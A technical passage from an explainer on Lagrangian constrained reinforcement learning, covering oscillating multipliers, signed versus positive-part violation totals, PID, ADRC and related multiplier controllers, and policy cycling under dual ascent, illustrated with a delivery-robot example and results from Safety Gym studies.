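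Suppose h = 0.2, the limit is 0.4 and α = 0.25. At the solution, x = 0.4 and the multiplier balances the pull of the reward, so λ = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Training starts at x = 1 and λ = 0.

| Training time | Harm x | Multiplier λ | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | Training starts |
| 3.6 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Harm reaches the limit and the multiplier peaks |
| 6.4 | 0.08 | 0.18 | Harm is at its lowest |
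| 10.0 | 0.40 | 0.01 | Harm is back at the limit, with almost no penalty |
| 12.8 | 0.57 | 0.09 | The second violation peaks |
| 16.4 | 0.40 | 0.18 | Harm falls to the limit again |
| 19.2 | 0.31 | 0.14 | Harm turns upward again |

The damping ratio, h/(2√α), determines how strongly the system swings. If the ratio is 1 or more, the system approaches the limit without crossing it. Here the ratio is 0.2, so each swing is about 53% as large as the one before. The multiplier peaks at nearly three times its final value.

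Stooke and colleagues point out that the multiplier update is an integral controller, which acts on the accumulated error, and that a quarter-cycle lag between cost and multiplier is typical of a badly tuned one. In the example, friction makes the lag slightly longer. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also traces the oscillations to lag, with the multiplier falling behind disturbances while the policy keeps changing. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same lag when a network produces a separate multiplier for each state, and reports that the network makes the oscillation worse.

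Real training happens in discrete rounds, so the order of updates also affects the swings. Suppose each round advances the example by one unit of training time. With simultaneous updates, the swing grows by about 2.5% per round until the bounds on harm and on the multiplier stop it. With alternating updates, multiplier first, the swing shrinks by about 11% per round.

### A slower multiplier swings less but protects later

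Lowering α slows the multiplier and raises the damping ratio, which reduces oscillation, but it also increases the total violation. This is the amount by which harm exceeds the limit, added up over training time. The last column of this table shows it for the same example.

| Dual rate α | Damping ratio | Lowest harm | Second peak | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 2.2 |
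| 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | Stays above 0.40 | None | 12.0 |

With α = 0.01 the training curve does not oscillate, but the person suffers more than five times as much harm above the limit as with α = 0.25, because the penalty builds up so slowly. A smooth curve is therefore a poor sign of safety when it results from a slowly growing penalty.

The overshoot also depends on where training starts. An untrained agent may do little harm because it hasn't learned to do anything yet. If the example starts at x = 0 instead of x = 1, the multiplier stays at zero until harm reaches the limit, and harm is still rising at that point. In this case a faster multiplier reduces the first overshoot. Harm peaks at 0.84 when α is 0.01, and at 0.58 when α is 0.25.

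Experiments disagree about the effect of the step size, perhaps partly because they did not all change the same steps. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, ran plain primal-dual training on a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions, five steps per episode and one constraint. The policy kept breaking the constraint until training ended, and a larger learning rate made the swings faster but no smaller. Their learning rate scales both the policy step and the multiplier step, so raising it mostly speeds up the same motion. Stooke and colleagues changed only the multiplier's step size on simulated robots, and the swings became both faster and smaller.

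The units of harm also affect damping. Platt and Barr note that multiplying the constraint by a constant k changes the path to the solution but not the solution itself. As k grows, damped oscillation sets in, then the oscillations get faster and convergence takes longer. Because k enters both the harm gradient and the multiplier update, it multiplies α by k². If a designer switches from minutes of noise to seconds and leaves the step sizes alone, α effectively rises 3,600-fold and the damping ratio falls to a sixtieth. With one limit per person, two people whose harm is measured on different scales can therefore see very different swings under identical settings.

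### Which limits provoke swings

Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, argue informally that very tight and very loose limits rarely cause oscillation. Suppose a person's harm cost lies between 0 and a maximum B. If the limit is 0, harm can never be below it, so the multiplier never falls. It rises until avoiding harm outweighs everything else. If the limit is B, harm can never exceed it, so the multiplier falls to zero and the agent pursues only its reward. In both cases the agent ends up optimizing a single objective, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Only a limit in between makes the multiplier go up and down.

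They illustrate this with a simulated walking robot that has to keep its height below a threshold. Training was steady at the extreme thresholds, but at intermediate ones a single run alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which met it without doing the task. Averaging over several runs hid these swings. Anyone checking for harm during training therefore needs the curve for each run and, with separate limits, the curve for each person's harm.

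In a second test, the agent had to catch falling balls with a paddle, and each step it spent on the left side of the screen counted toward a limit that allowed about one trip there per episode. With standard training, the agent went through phases of lingering on the left, which broke the limit while the multiplier rose sharply, and phases of ignoring every ball that fell there. It rarely made the short trip that would have let it catch a ball on the left and stay within the limit.

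The argument is about absolute amounts of harm, and overshooting a tight limit looks worse in relative terms. In the one-person example with α = 0.25, suppose the limit is 0.05. Harm can't go below zero, so it can undershoot the limit by at most 0.05, and the rebound is about 53% of that. Harm next peaks at roughly 0.076. The excess of 0.026 is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is about half the limit, which is not negligible if the limit caps the probability of an injury.

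Oscillation also requires a conflict between the task and the limit. Müller and colleagues constructed the constraint to oppose the reward. If they had drawn both at random, the two vectors would have been almost perpendicular, as random vectors in many dimensions are, and the agent could have met the constraint easily. A person's multiplier is less likely to oscillate when the harm to that person has little to do with how well the agent performs its task.

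Benchmark results can understate oscillation. Moskovitz and colleagues found that earlier researchers had set the thresholds in one suite of constrained control tasks at extreme values to avoid it. Good results on those tasks are therefore weak evidence of how training behaves with limits in the middle of the range.

However, an intermediate limit doesn't always cause trouble. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulates a factory that chooses how much to produce and whether to use dirty or clean energy. Its carbon budget is 30% of what the most profitable unconstrained policy would emit. With plain dual ascent, the multiplier rose from zero and settled at about 1.40. Its peak was within 1% of that value, and Rawat concludes that there was little overshoot.

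This result is stronger evidence about the multiplier than about the emissions. Across ten runs, final emissions averaged 28.4 against a budget of 31.35, with a standard error of 3.6. That implies a standard deviation of about 11 between runs, so some runs probably ended over budget. The multiplier also settled 17% above the correct price of 1.20, which Rawat computed exactly by linear programming. The case shows that a multiplier can settle with almost no overshoot on a small problem with one limit, but it doesn't show that harm is steady whenever the multiplier is.

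### Counting violations with and without cancellation

Swings make it important how a training program, or a proof, adds up violations. Let π_k be the policy in round k. There are two common totals for person i over K rounds:

signed total = Σ_k (J_i(π_k) − d_i)

positive-part total = Σ_k max(0, J_i(π_k) − d_i)

In the signed total, a round with harm below the limit offsets a round with harm above it. Researchers call this error cancellation. The positive-part total adds up only the excess harm from rounds above the limit, so later rounds below the limit cannot reduce it. Müller and colleagues call a guarantee on the signed total weak and a guarantee on the positive-part total strong. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the corresponding violations soft and hard.

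Suppose a person's limit is 0.4 and their harm alternates between 0.7 and 0.1. After 1,000 rounds, the policy has exceeded the limit by 0.3 in 500 of them, so the positive-part total is 150. The signed total is zero because the rounds below the limit cancel those above it. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) notes that a guarantee on the positive-part total implies one on the signed total, but not the reverse.

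Signed guarantees are much easier to prove, and the multiplier update shows why. Each round adds η(J_i − d_i) to the multiplier, and clipping at zero can only make it larger. If the multiplier starts at zero, then

Σ_k (J_i(π_k) − d_i) ≤ λ_i / η,

where λ_i is its value after the last round. Any program that keeps the multiplier bounded therefore has a bound on the signed total, and a multiplier that swings forever between two values is bounded. In the one-person example, the signed total is 0.12/0.25 = 0.48, while the positive-part total is 2.2, more than four times as much.

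According to *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), earlier Lagrangian guarantees rely on cancellation because oscillations keep individual policies from coming close to meeting the limits. In experiments by Müller and colleagues, plain training did better on the signed total, while a version with extra terms to damp the oscillations did better on the positive-part total.

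The signed total doesn't show when a person was harmed or whether later restraint helped them. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the example of automated anesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible damage. An overly cautious dose the next day doesn't undo that damage. Cancellation also assumes that the same person is still there to benefit, but a household that moves away after a noisy month doesn't benefit if the next month is quiet.

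Signed totals suit some kinds of harm. Zhou and colleagues describe them as the standard measure for budgets and long-run averages. For example, if a household has agreed to a certain number of disturbances per year and doesn't mind when they come, a quiet week makes up for a busy one.

The positive-part total doesn't show how violations are distributed across rounds. A total of 50 over 10,000 rounds could mean 500 rounds at 0.1 over the limit or 50 rounds at 1.0 over it, and for many injuries the second would be far worse. The total also leaves out all harm below the limit. Because J_i is an average, good and bad episodes under the same policy cancel before either total is computed.

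A bound on the positive-part total limits how often serious violations can happen. If the total is V, at most V/ε rounds can exceed the limit by ε or more. The strength of this guarantee depends on how fast V grows. Müller and colleagues proved that V grows no faster than about K^0.93 under their damped method, where K is the number of episodes. The average violation per episode then shrinks like K^−0.07, so the bound guarantees a tenfold reduction only after roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ times as many episodes. They say that their theoretical settings are too pessimistic and that the method did better in simulation. Zuo and colleagues have since proved a bound that barely grows with K. Their method also damps the swings, but it tightens every limit by a safety margin that shrinks as the agent learns. The average violation then falls about tenfold with ten times as many episodes. Both proofs are for problems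 with a finite list of states and actions, and both bound the largest total over all the constraints, so with one limit per person they would cover the person with the largest total violation.

Neither kind of total guarantees safety in every round. Even a constant bound allows a large violation at the start, where the worst violation in the one-person example occurs. Müller and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable when the agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, since it can't know that an action is harmful until it has tried it. Ruling out early violations requires further assumptions, such as that the designer already knows a safe policy.

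It also matters which policy a guarantee covers. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the policy their algorithm returns in each round from the one it executes, which sometimes takes random actions to explore. For their soft-violation method, the signed total grows like √K for the returned policies and like K^¾ for the executed ones, each at its own best setting. People near the agent bear the harm of the executed policy, including its exploration, so a bound on the returned policy can leave out some of that harm.

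## Controlling each multiplier with proportional and derivative terms

Under dual ascent, a multiplier lags behind the harm because it responds only to the accumulated error. Engineers who design thermostats and cruise controls usually correct this kind of lag with a PID controller, which adds terms proportional to the present error (P), its accumulated sum, or integral (I), and its rate of change, or derivative (D). Stooke and colleagues applied PID control to multipliers in 2020.

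### The PID update

Their update handles one cost. Written for person i, it replaces the multiplier line of the training loop with these:

```
start with I_i = 0 and prev_i = 0
in each round:
    Δ_i = J_i − d_i                      (present error)
    D_i = max(0, J_i − prev_i)           (rise since last round)
    I_i = max(0, I_i + Δ_i)              (accumulated sum)
    λ_i = max(0, K_P Δ_i + K_I I_i + K_D D_i)
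    prev_i = J_i
```

The designer chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. If K_P and K_D are zero, the multiplier is K_I times the accumulated sum, which is dual ascent with step size η = K_I.

The floor under the sum stops a safe period from building up credit. Without it, 100 rounds at 0.1 below the limit would take the sum to −10, and the person would then endure 100 rounds at 0.1 above the limit before the integral term penalized harm again. The multiplier has a separate floor, so the proportional term can push it to zero for a round without erasing the sum. The derivative term counts only increases in harm, so it doesn't weaken a person's protection when harm starts to fall. The proportional term is not itself clipped, so it is negative and lowers the multiplier when harm is below the limit.

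Once harm stays at the limit, the error and the derivative are both zero, and the multiplier equals K_I times the sum. The multiplier keeps the interpretation described earlier, and the two new terms affect only how training reaches this point. Reaching it requires the integral term. In the one-person example, a proportional term alone with a gain of 0.8 would leave harm permanently at 0.52, above the limit of 0.4, because it applies a penalty only while harm exceeds the limit.

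*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the sum of past errors grows quickly when the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe, and replaces it with a weighted average of recent errors. The average stops the runaway growth, but it fades to zero once harm reaches the limit. The controller then has no lasting integral term, so harm to a person with an active limit settles somewhat above that limit.

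### The proportional term acts as friction

In the one-person example, the proportional term changes at the rate K_P ẋ, so the equation of motion becomes

ẍ + (h + K_P)ẋ + α(x − d) = 0.

The proportional gain K_P adds to the friction h. With h = 0.2 and α = 0.25, the damping ratio is (0.2 + K_P)/(2 × 0.5), so a gain of 0.8 raises it from 0.2 to 1. Starting from x = 1, harm now falls to the limit of 0.4 at time 3.3, dips to 0.375 and returns to 0.4 without exceeding it again. Under dual ascent, there was a second violation that peaked at 0.57.

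The total violation falls from 2.2 to 0.6, mostly because the proportional term responds to the first measurement and starts the multiplier at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 instead of zero. Some programs start the multiplier at zero and add K_P times each later change in harm. This gives the same damping ratio and no second violation, but the total violation is 2.4, slightly more than with dual ascent. It is higher because the proportional term holds the multiplier down as harm falls, without having raised it first.

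For a policy with many parameters, Stooke and colleagues show that the proportional term changes the friction matrix from A to A + K_P ∇J∇Jᵀ. The added matrix never reduces damping, and it acts only along the gradient of this person's harm. The delivery robot's Lagrangian had no curvature and therefore no friction, so the proportional term would supply it. A quadratic penalty on violations has a closely related effect, and *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves that the penalty and the proportional term are interchangeable for limits that must hold with equality.

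Too much friction can slow the approach to the limit. With a gain of 3, harm in the example drops to 0.42 within two units of time, but then falls so slowly that it is still 0.41 at time 10. If training ends at that point, the resulting policy slightly exceeds the limit.

### The derivative term slows the approach

The proportional and integral terms can't penalize harm until it exceeds the limit, unless the integral term still holds a sum from an earlier violation. The derivative term responds to any rise in harm, so it can act before harm reaches the limit. In the spring analogy, it adds mass, so harm accelerates less under the same forces.

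The difference is clearest for an agent that starts out harmless. The table uses the one-person example with α = 0.25 and x = 0 at the start. When used, the proportional term has a gain of 0.8 and the derivative term has a gain of 1.

| Terms in use | Time when harm reaches the limit | Peak harm (limit 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Integral only | 2.6 | 0.58 |
| Integral and proportional | 2.6 | 0.49 |
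| Integral and derivative | 5.1 | 0.54 |
| All three | 3.1 | 0.48 |

Adding only the derivative term makes harm rise half as fast from the beginning. With all three terms, the negative proportional term cancels the derivative term at first, and the penalty appears only when harm passes 0.2. The designer therefore has to balance the proportional and derivative gains. Extra mass without extra friction also makes swings die out more slowly, and Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control may be prone to instability.

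Noise is a bigger obstacle. If each measurement of harm has an independent error with standard deviation s, the difference between two rounds has an error with standard deviation of about 1.4s. The derivative term counts only increases, so these errors don't cancel. If the noise is normally distributed and the true harm hasn't changed, they add 0.56 K_D s to the term on average. With s = 0.2 and K_D = 1, that is 0.11, almost as large as this person's multiplier at the solution, 0.12.

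Stooke and colleagues smoothed the measurements to reduce noise. Their derivative term used a moving average of the constraint cost that kept 90% of its old value each round, and compared it with the average from 15 rounds earlier. Compared with subtracting consecutive raw measurements, this cuts the noise to about a fifth if errors are independent, and makes a steady trend show up 15 times as strongly. The proportional term had its own average, which kept 95% of its old value. Smoothing adds delay, which is the problem these terms were meant to address. The measurements in the proportional term's average have a mean age of 19 rounds.

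### The Safety Gym experiments of 2020

Stooke and colleagues tested their controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. A robot crosses an open floor to reach a goal or press a button, and each contact with a hazard adds to a cost. The hazards often lie on the way to the goal, so reward and safety conflict. The robots ranged from a moving point to Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps.

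The main comparison used four combinations of robot and task, with cost limits from 25 to 200. The team varied the integral gain from roughly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹ and combined each value with a proportional gain of 0, 0.25 or 1. They measured safety by adding up the amounts by which cost exceeded its limit during training, without offsetting them when cost fell below the limit.

Adding the proportional term reduced this total in all four settings for integral gains below about 10⁻¹. On the harder Doggo task, it also gave combinations of high reward and low violation that dual ascent did not reach at any tested gain. Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot in another Doggo task. Two further tests raised the cost limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 and from 50 to 100, and the derivative term made the cost climb more gradually toward the new limit. This gradual rise would be useful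 if a household agreed to a higher limit and the robot had to adjust without overshooting it.

A high integral gain can suppress the swings without a proportional term, but Stooke and colleagues found that it lowers the reward. At a gain of 10⁻¹, the share of the gradient devoted to safety jumped between its extremes from round to round, so the agent had few rounds in which to learn the task. With a gain of 10⁻³ and a proportional term, the share stayed fairly steady and the agent could work on reward in every round.

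These results set a new standard for Safety Gym in 2020. The experiments used what the paper calls "a single, all-encompassing cost", in which every hazard counted toward one total with one multiplier. They are good evidence that a PID controller can steady one multiplier, but they did not test several controllers acting on the same policy.

### Matching the sizes of the gradients

The right gains depend on the units of reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy stays the same but the correct multiplier is ten times as large, so every gain has to be ten times as large too. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the harm gradient to the length of the reward gradient. With u = λ/(1 + λ), the policy follows

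(1 − u)∇R − uβ∇J, where β = |∇R| / |∇J|.

At λ = 1, the reward and harm gradients are now equally large. In one test that multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10, the three training curves differed greatly with a fixed β = 1 but were nearly identical with matched gradients.

The rescaling changes what the multiplier λ means. At the solution for a single active limit, the reward gradient equals the unscaled multiplier times the harm gradient, so β equals the unscaled multiplier and λ should settle at 1 whatever that value is. To find how much reward the system gives up to protect a person, a reader would have to look at λβ instead of λ. With several people, a program could compute a separate β_i for each harm gradient, but the multipliers would no longer all settle at 1, because the reward gradient balances a sum of harm gradients.

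The units of harm affect both the harm gradient and the measured violation, and matching corrects only the gradient. Dividing each person's violation by their limit would correct the violation too. Matching is also risky for people whom the policy hardly affects, because their harm gradient is close to zero and mostly noise, and matching would magnify it to the size of the reward gradient.

### Smoothing the proportional term

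*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* turns the smoothing into part of the update rule and drops the derivative term. Its method, νPI, keeps a moving average ξ of the error e = J − d and updates the multiplier by

ξ_t = νξ_{t−1} + (1 − ν)e_t

λ_{t+1} = max(0, λ_t + κ_i e_t + κ_p(ξ_t − ξ_{t−1})).

With ν = 0, this is a plain proportional-integral (PI) controller. The second line shows where the damping comes from. The multiplier rises faster than under dual ascent when the violation is growing, and more slowly when it is shrinking. If the violation shrinks fast enough, the multiplier falls even while the person is still above their limit. For example, suppose κ_i = 0.25, κ_p = 0.8 and ν = 0, and the violation drops from 0.3 to 0.2. Dual ascent would raise the multiplier by 0.05, whereas νPI lowers it by 0.03. This prevents harm from dropping far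 below the limit later, but it relies on the improvement being real, and a lucky batch can also lower the measured violation.

The paper also explains why momentum, a standard way to speed up neural network training, is a poor choice for multipliers. It proves that the two common forms of momentum are special cases of νPI, and that the usual positive settings correspond to a negative κ_p, which removes friction. In the one-person example, with one round per unit of time, a coefficient of 0.5 in Polyak's momentum, the older form, corresponds to κ_p = −0.25, which is enough to cancel the friction of 0.2.

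The experiments involve supervised learning, but two of them have several constraints. In the first, a classifier had to give positive predictions at the same rate to ten groups defined by race and gender. Without averaging (ν = 0), the proportional term amplified noise and the multipliers became unstable. With ν = 0.99, the largest violation fell faster than under dual ascent, and training accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 89% for dual ascent. Both methods ended with a largest violation of about 1.7%.

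The second experiment limited each of several layers of an image classifier to 30% of its connections. Dual ascent overshot, leaving the layers between 5.2 and 27.8 percentage points below their limits. With νPI, they ended between 1.7 points below and 0.1 above, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. The same proportional gain worked for all layers, so gains might not need separate tuning for each affected person. But measurements of harm to people are noisy, unlike counts of a layer's connections.

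An unsmoothed proportional term also adds to the small penalties that noise creates for people whose limits don't bind. For 100 people whose true harm is 0.05 below their limits, with a measurement error of 0.2, the multipliers total about 1.5 under dual ascent with η = 0.05. Adding a proportional gain of 0.8 raises the total to at least 4.6, so the reward accounts for less than a fifth of the rescaled gradient. Smoothing is nearly essential for separate harm limits, since averaging with ν = 0.95 cuts the proportional term's contribution to the total to below 0.1.

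### A moving target and a disturbance estimate

A PID controller reacts to whatever pushes harm away from the limit without identifying it. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) estimates that push and cancels it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* treats everything that affects the cost apart from the multiplier, including policy changes and noise, as one unknown disturbance. A small filter called an observer estimates it from recent costs. The method also replaces the fixed limit d with a target r that starts at the cost measured when training begins and moves smoothly to d. The multiplier is

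λ = (k₁ + ωk₂)(J − r) + (k₂ + ω)(J̇ − ṙ) + ωk₁∫(J − r)dt − r̈,

where k₁ and k₂ are gains and ω sets how quickly the observer adapts.

If the target is the limit, this is a PID controller whose three gains all depend on k₁, k₂ and ω. In practice, the new parts are therefore the moving target and the automatic choice of ω, which the program bases on how abruptly the cost has been changing. In a test with a simulated race car, the cost was above the limit for 33% of training with the full method, 54% without the automatic ω, 65% without the moving target, and 79% with ordinary PID.

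The paper reports that ADRC reduces the violation rate by up to 74%, the size of violations by 89% and the average cost by 67%. These headline figures match a single setting of k₁ on the race-car task, compared with PID. In the main comparison, across two tasks and four learning algorithms, ADRC always had a lower violation rate than PID, but the difference ranged from 2 to 30 percentage points. The tests again used a single cost.

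A drawback of the moving target is that if training starts with harm above someone's limit, the target starts above it too, so the method allows that harm for a while to avoid swings later. If training starts with a harmless agent, the target starts low and rises, which protects people more than a fixed limit would.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses no controller gains and computes the multiplier from scratch for each batch of episodes. Between its floor and ceiling, the multiplier equals a constant times (c + m − d), where c is the average cost, d is the cost limit, and m is a second average that gives more weight to episodes that score well under the current penalty. Including m allows the penalty to start before the average cost reaches the limit. In a benchmark where agents act on first-person images, the method earned more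 reward than a human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while keeping the average cost within the limit.

The rule does not keep track of past violations, so, like proportional control, it can leave a constraint violated. Yu and colleagues prove that it reaches the exact constrained optimum if the constant has one particular value, which depends on the optimal multiplier. For other values, some violation may remain, and they prove a bound on its size.

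### Studies in which PID control did not help

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,480 training runs on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a newer suite similar to Safety Gym. Of these, 2,000 were used to map how reward and cost depend on a fixed multiplier. The other 480 compared the best fixed multiplier, dual ascent and PID at two cost limits per task, with ten runs for each combination. No method was best in every case, and the ranking often changed between the two limits on the same task. The table gives some of the averages over the last 5% of training.

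| Task | Cost limit | Dual ascent: reward | Dual ascent: cost | PID: reward | PID: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circle | 10 | 42.4 | 9.6 | 41.3 | 4.1 |
| Point robot, circle | 25 | 41.8 | 19.9 | 46.1 | 23.4 |
| Point robot, goal | 10 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 22.3 | 27.5 |
| Point robot, button | 10 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 15.6 |
| Ant, speed limit | 25 | 3,387 | 27.8 | 3,332 | 18.6 |

The average cost was above the limit in 7 of the 16 combinations of task and limit with PID, and in 4 with dual ascent. The excesses under dual ascent were also small, at most 2.8.

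The gains probably explain much of this. Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, K_P = K_I = 10⁻⁴ and K_D = 0. They describe it as the most common in practice and list testing only one setting as a limitation. Dual ascent used a step size of 0.035, which is 350 times the PID controller's integral gain. The proportional gain was also small. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 with costs divided by 10, and even if that scaling also applied to the controller's input, their smaller gain was effectively 250 times as large.

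On the goal task with a limit of 10, for example, the best fixed multiplier was 4.67, while the controlled multiplier started at 1 and training lasted 1,750 epochs. If the program updated the multiplier once per epoch, the integral term could have raised it that far only if the cost averaged about 21 above the limit throughout training. Training probably ended before the multiplier could rise enough. The study is good evidence that a common default setting can fail badly, but it provides little evidence about a controller with a substantial proportional gain.

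Spoor and colleagues also used gradient matching in all their runs. In theory, this should bring the best multiplier close to 1, but their best fixed values ranged from 0.07 to 7.95. The multiplier therefore still needs tuning, though matching makes this easier.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) tells the agent how much of its safety budget remains, so that every episode can stay within it. Sootla and colleagues also tested PID control, with gains closer to those of Stooke and colleagues (K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01). It made training somewhat more stable, but even after considerable tuning, they saw no significant difference in performance from the plain Lagrangian version.

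PID could do little to help on the tasks Sootla and colleagues used. In the point-robot task, the limit on average cost was 20, and an agent trained without a safety constraint averaged 16.2. The limit therefore did not bind, so the correct multiplier was zero and there was no oscillation for PID to damp. The limit did bind on a robot-arm task, but none of the Lagrangian methods converged. Sootla and colleagues also judged whether each episode stayed within its budget, while this kind of multiplier responds only to the average. In the point-robot task, the worst 1% of episodes cost about 55 or more with the plain Lagrangian method and 60 or more with PID.

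Other comparisons favour PID. In the main ADRC experiments, where PID was a baseline, it had a lower violation rate than dual ascent in seven of eight combinations of task and algorithm. PID seems to help when the limit binds, the controller gains are large enough to matter, and violations are measured over the whole of training.

Choosing those gains is the main difficulty. *CSPO* (2026) notes that PID control reduces oscillation but adds settings to tune, and separate gains for each of N people would require tuning 3N gains. Shared gains are more practical if the program first puts everyone's harm on a common scale. Even then, one person's multiplier changes the policy that everyone else's controller responds to. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, warn that interacting constraint gradients can destabilize the multipliers.

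## When the right multipliers still do not give the right policy

A controller can bring a multiplier to its correct value and hold it there, but the correct multipliers may not determine the policy. In the delivery robot example, the correct multipliers are 4 for household A and 3 for household B. At those values every policy maximizes the Lagrangian, so maximizing it does not pick out the right policy, which sends 30% of trips past A and 20% past B.

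Small errors in the multipliers break the tie, but they never make that split the best response. The best response is then usually to take the same route on every trip, as with fixed weights.

The same thing happens whenever the limits force an agent to randomize. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, explains why. With fixed multipliers, maximizing the Lagrangian is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which always has an optimal policy that never randomizes. But the best allowed policy also maximizes the Lagrangian at the correct multipliers. If that policy has to randomize, the Lagrangian has at least two maximizers, and at least one of them does not solve the constrained problem. Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the assumption that an agent only needs the correct weights.

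A policy that changes in small steps can still converge to the right split if something, such as the proportional term of a PID controller, damps its oscillations. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a reward for randomness, which makes the maximizer unique. Other remedies let the multipliers keep cycling and make use of the cycle.

### Dual ascent circles the answer

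Suppose the robot computes its exact best response at the start of each round, uses it for every trip in that round, and then updates the multipliers with a step size of 1. When two routes tie, it takes the faster one.

| Round | Multipliers at the start (A, B) | Net minutes past A | Net minutes past B | Route on every trip | Multipliers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | A | 0.7, 0 |
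| 2 | 0.7, 0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | A | 1.4, 0 |
| 3 | 1.4, 0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | B | 1.1, 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.1, 0.8 | 2.9 | 2.2 | A | 1.8, 0.6 |
| 15 | 3.8, 3.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | A | 4.5, 3.4 |
| 16 | 4.5, 3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 | Detour | 4.2, 3.2 |

In the first 14 rounds the multipliers are still growing, and the robot never takes the detour. It passes A in eight of those rounds and B in six. From round 15 it repeats a cycle of ten rounds: A, detour, detour, A, B, detour, A, detour, B, detour. Each cycle has three rounds past A, two past B and five on the detour, which matches both limits exactly and saves an average of 1.8 minutes per trip.

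The long-run averages therefore approach the limits. Household A's average harm falls from 0.34 after 100 rounds to 0.304 after 1,000, and household B's falls from 0.23 to 0.203. But every policy in the cycle is far from the right one, because each sends every trip past one door or past none. If the designer stops training at a random point in the cycle and keeps the latest policy, there is a 30% chance that every future trip goes past household A. A smaller step size keeps the multipliers closer to 4 and 3, but the robot still uses a single route in nearly every round.

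Lu and colleagues show similar swings in a standard primal-dual method on a one-step choice between two actions. The method's policy changed gradually but kept oscillating.

### A guarantee for the run but not for the policy

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that these averages come out right in general. They assume that some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, that rewards and costs are bounded, and that each round's measurements are correct on average. The agent has to use a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at the current multipliers and keep updating those multipliers for as long as it runs. Then, with probability 1, the long-run average of every constrained quantity meets its limit. The expected long-run reward falls short of the best allowed reward by at most

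ηB²/2,

where η is the multiplier step size and B bounds how far one round's measurements can be from the limits. The proof applies B to all the limits taken together, so with many people the possible loss grows unless the step size shrinks.

The theorem covers the sequence of actions the agent takes over time. It doesn't guarantee that any one policy in the sequence meets the limits, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues stress that if the updates stop at some round, the current policy can't be expected to be close to optimal.

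In one example, an agent monitors two regions. From home it must move to one of them, and from there it can stay or return home. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at home. These limits are minimum times rather than maximum harms, but the multipliers work the same way with the signs reversed. The best policy flips a fair coin between the two available actions at every step, which gives each region exactly a third of the time.

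No choice of multipliers makes this policy the only optimal one. If both are below 1, the best response is to return home at every opportunity, which leaves only half of the agent's time for two regions that together need two-thirds. If the multiplier for region 1 is above 1 and the larger of the two, the agent goes to region 1 and never leaves. If both are exactly 1, every step earns the same, so every policy is optimal.

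Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran this example for 1,000 rounds of ten steps each. In each round, the agent followed the best response to the current multipliers. It switched abruptly between always leaving region 1 and always staying there. It spent a third of its time in region 1 on average over the whole run, but the share was not a third in any round they plotted.

Ordinary primal-dual training, which moves the policy by small gradient steps, took 400,000 rounds and showed the same switching, but with a long delay. The multiplier for region 1 passed 1 at about round 382,000, but the policy began to stay in region 1 only at about round 390,000. While the agent relearned the behaviour that the new multipliers required, the multiplier kept rising and the shortfall kept growing. With a harm limit, such a delay would leave a person exposed for thousands of rounds after their multiplier had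 become large enough to protect them.

### Averaging the policies

Since the average over the cycle is right, a designer can store the policies and choose among them at random. If the robot draws one of the ten policies in its cycle before every trip, it passes A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.2, as the limits require. If the designer instead draws one policy and installs it permanently, household A's expected harm is still 0.3, but it has a 30% chance of bearing every trip and a 70% chance of bearing none.

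Lu and colleagues object to such mixtures for two reasons. The program has to store every policy, which takes a lot of memory when each one is a large network. The limits also hold only on average over the random choice of policy, so any single policy may break them badly. Drawing a new policy for each episode partly addresses the second objection. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) compares this with using several stored policies in turn. With fresh draws, the paper's bound on total violation grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of episodes, even when episodes with little harm cannot offset harmful ones.

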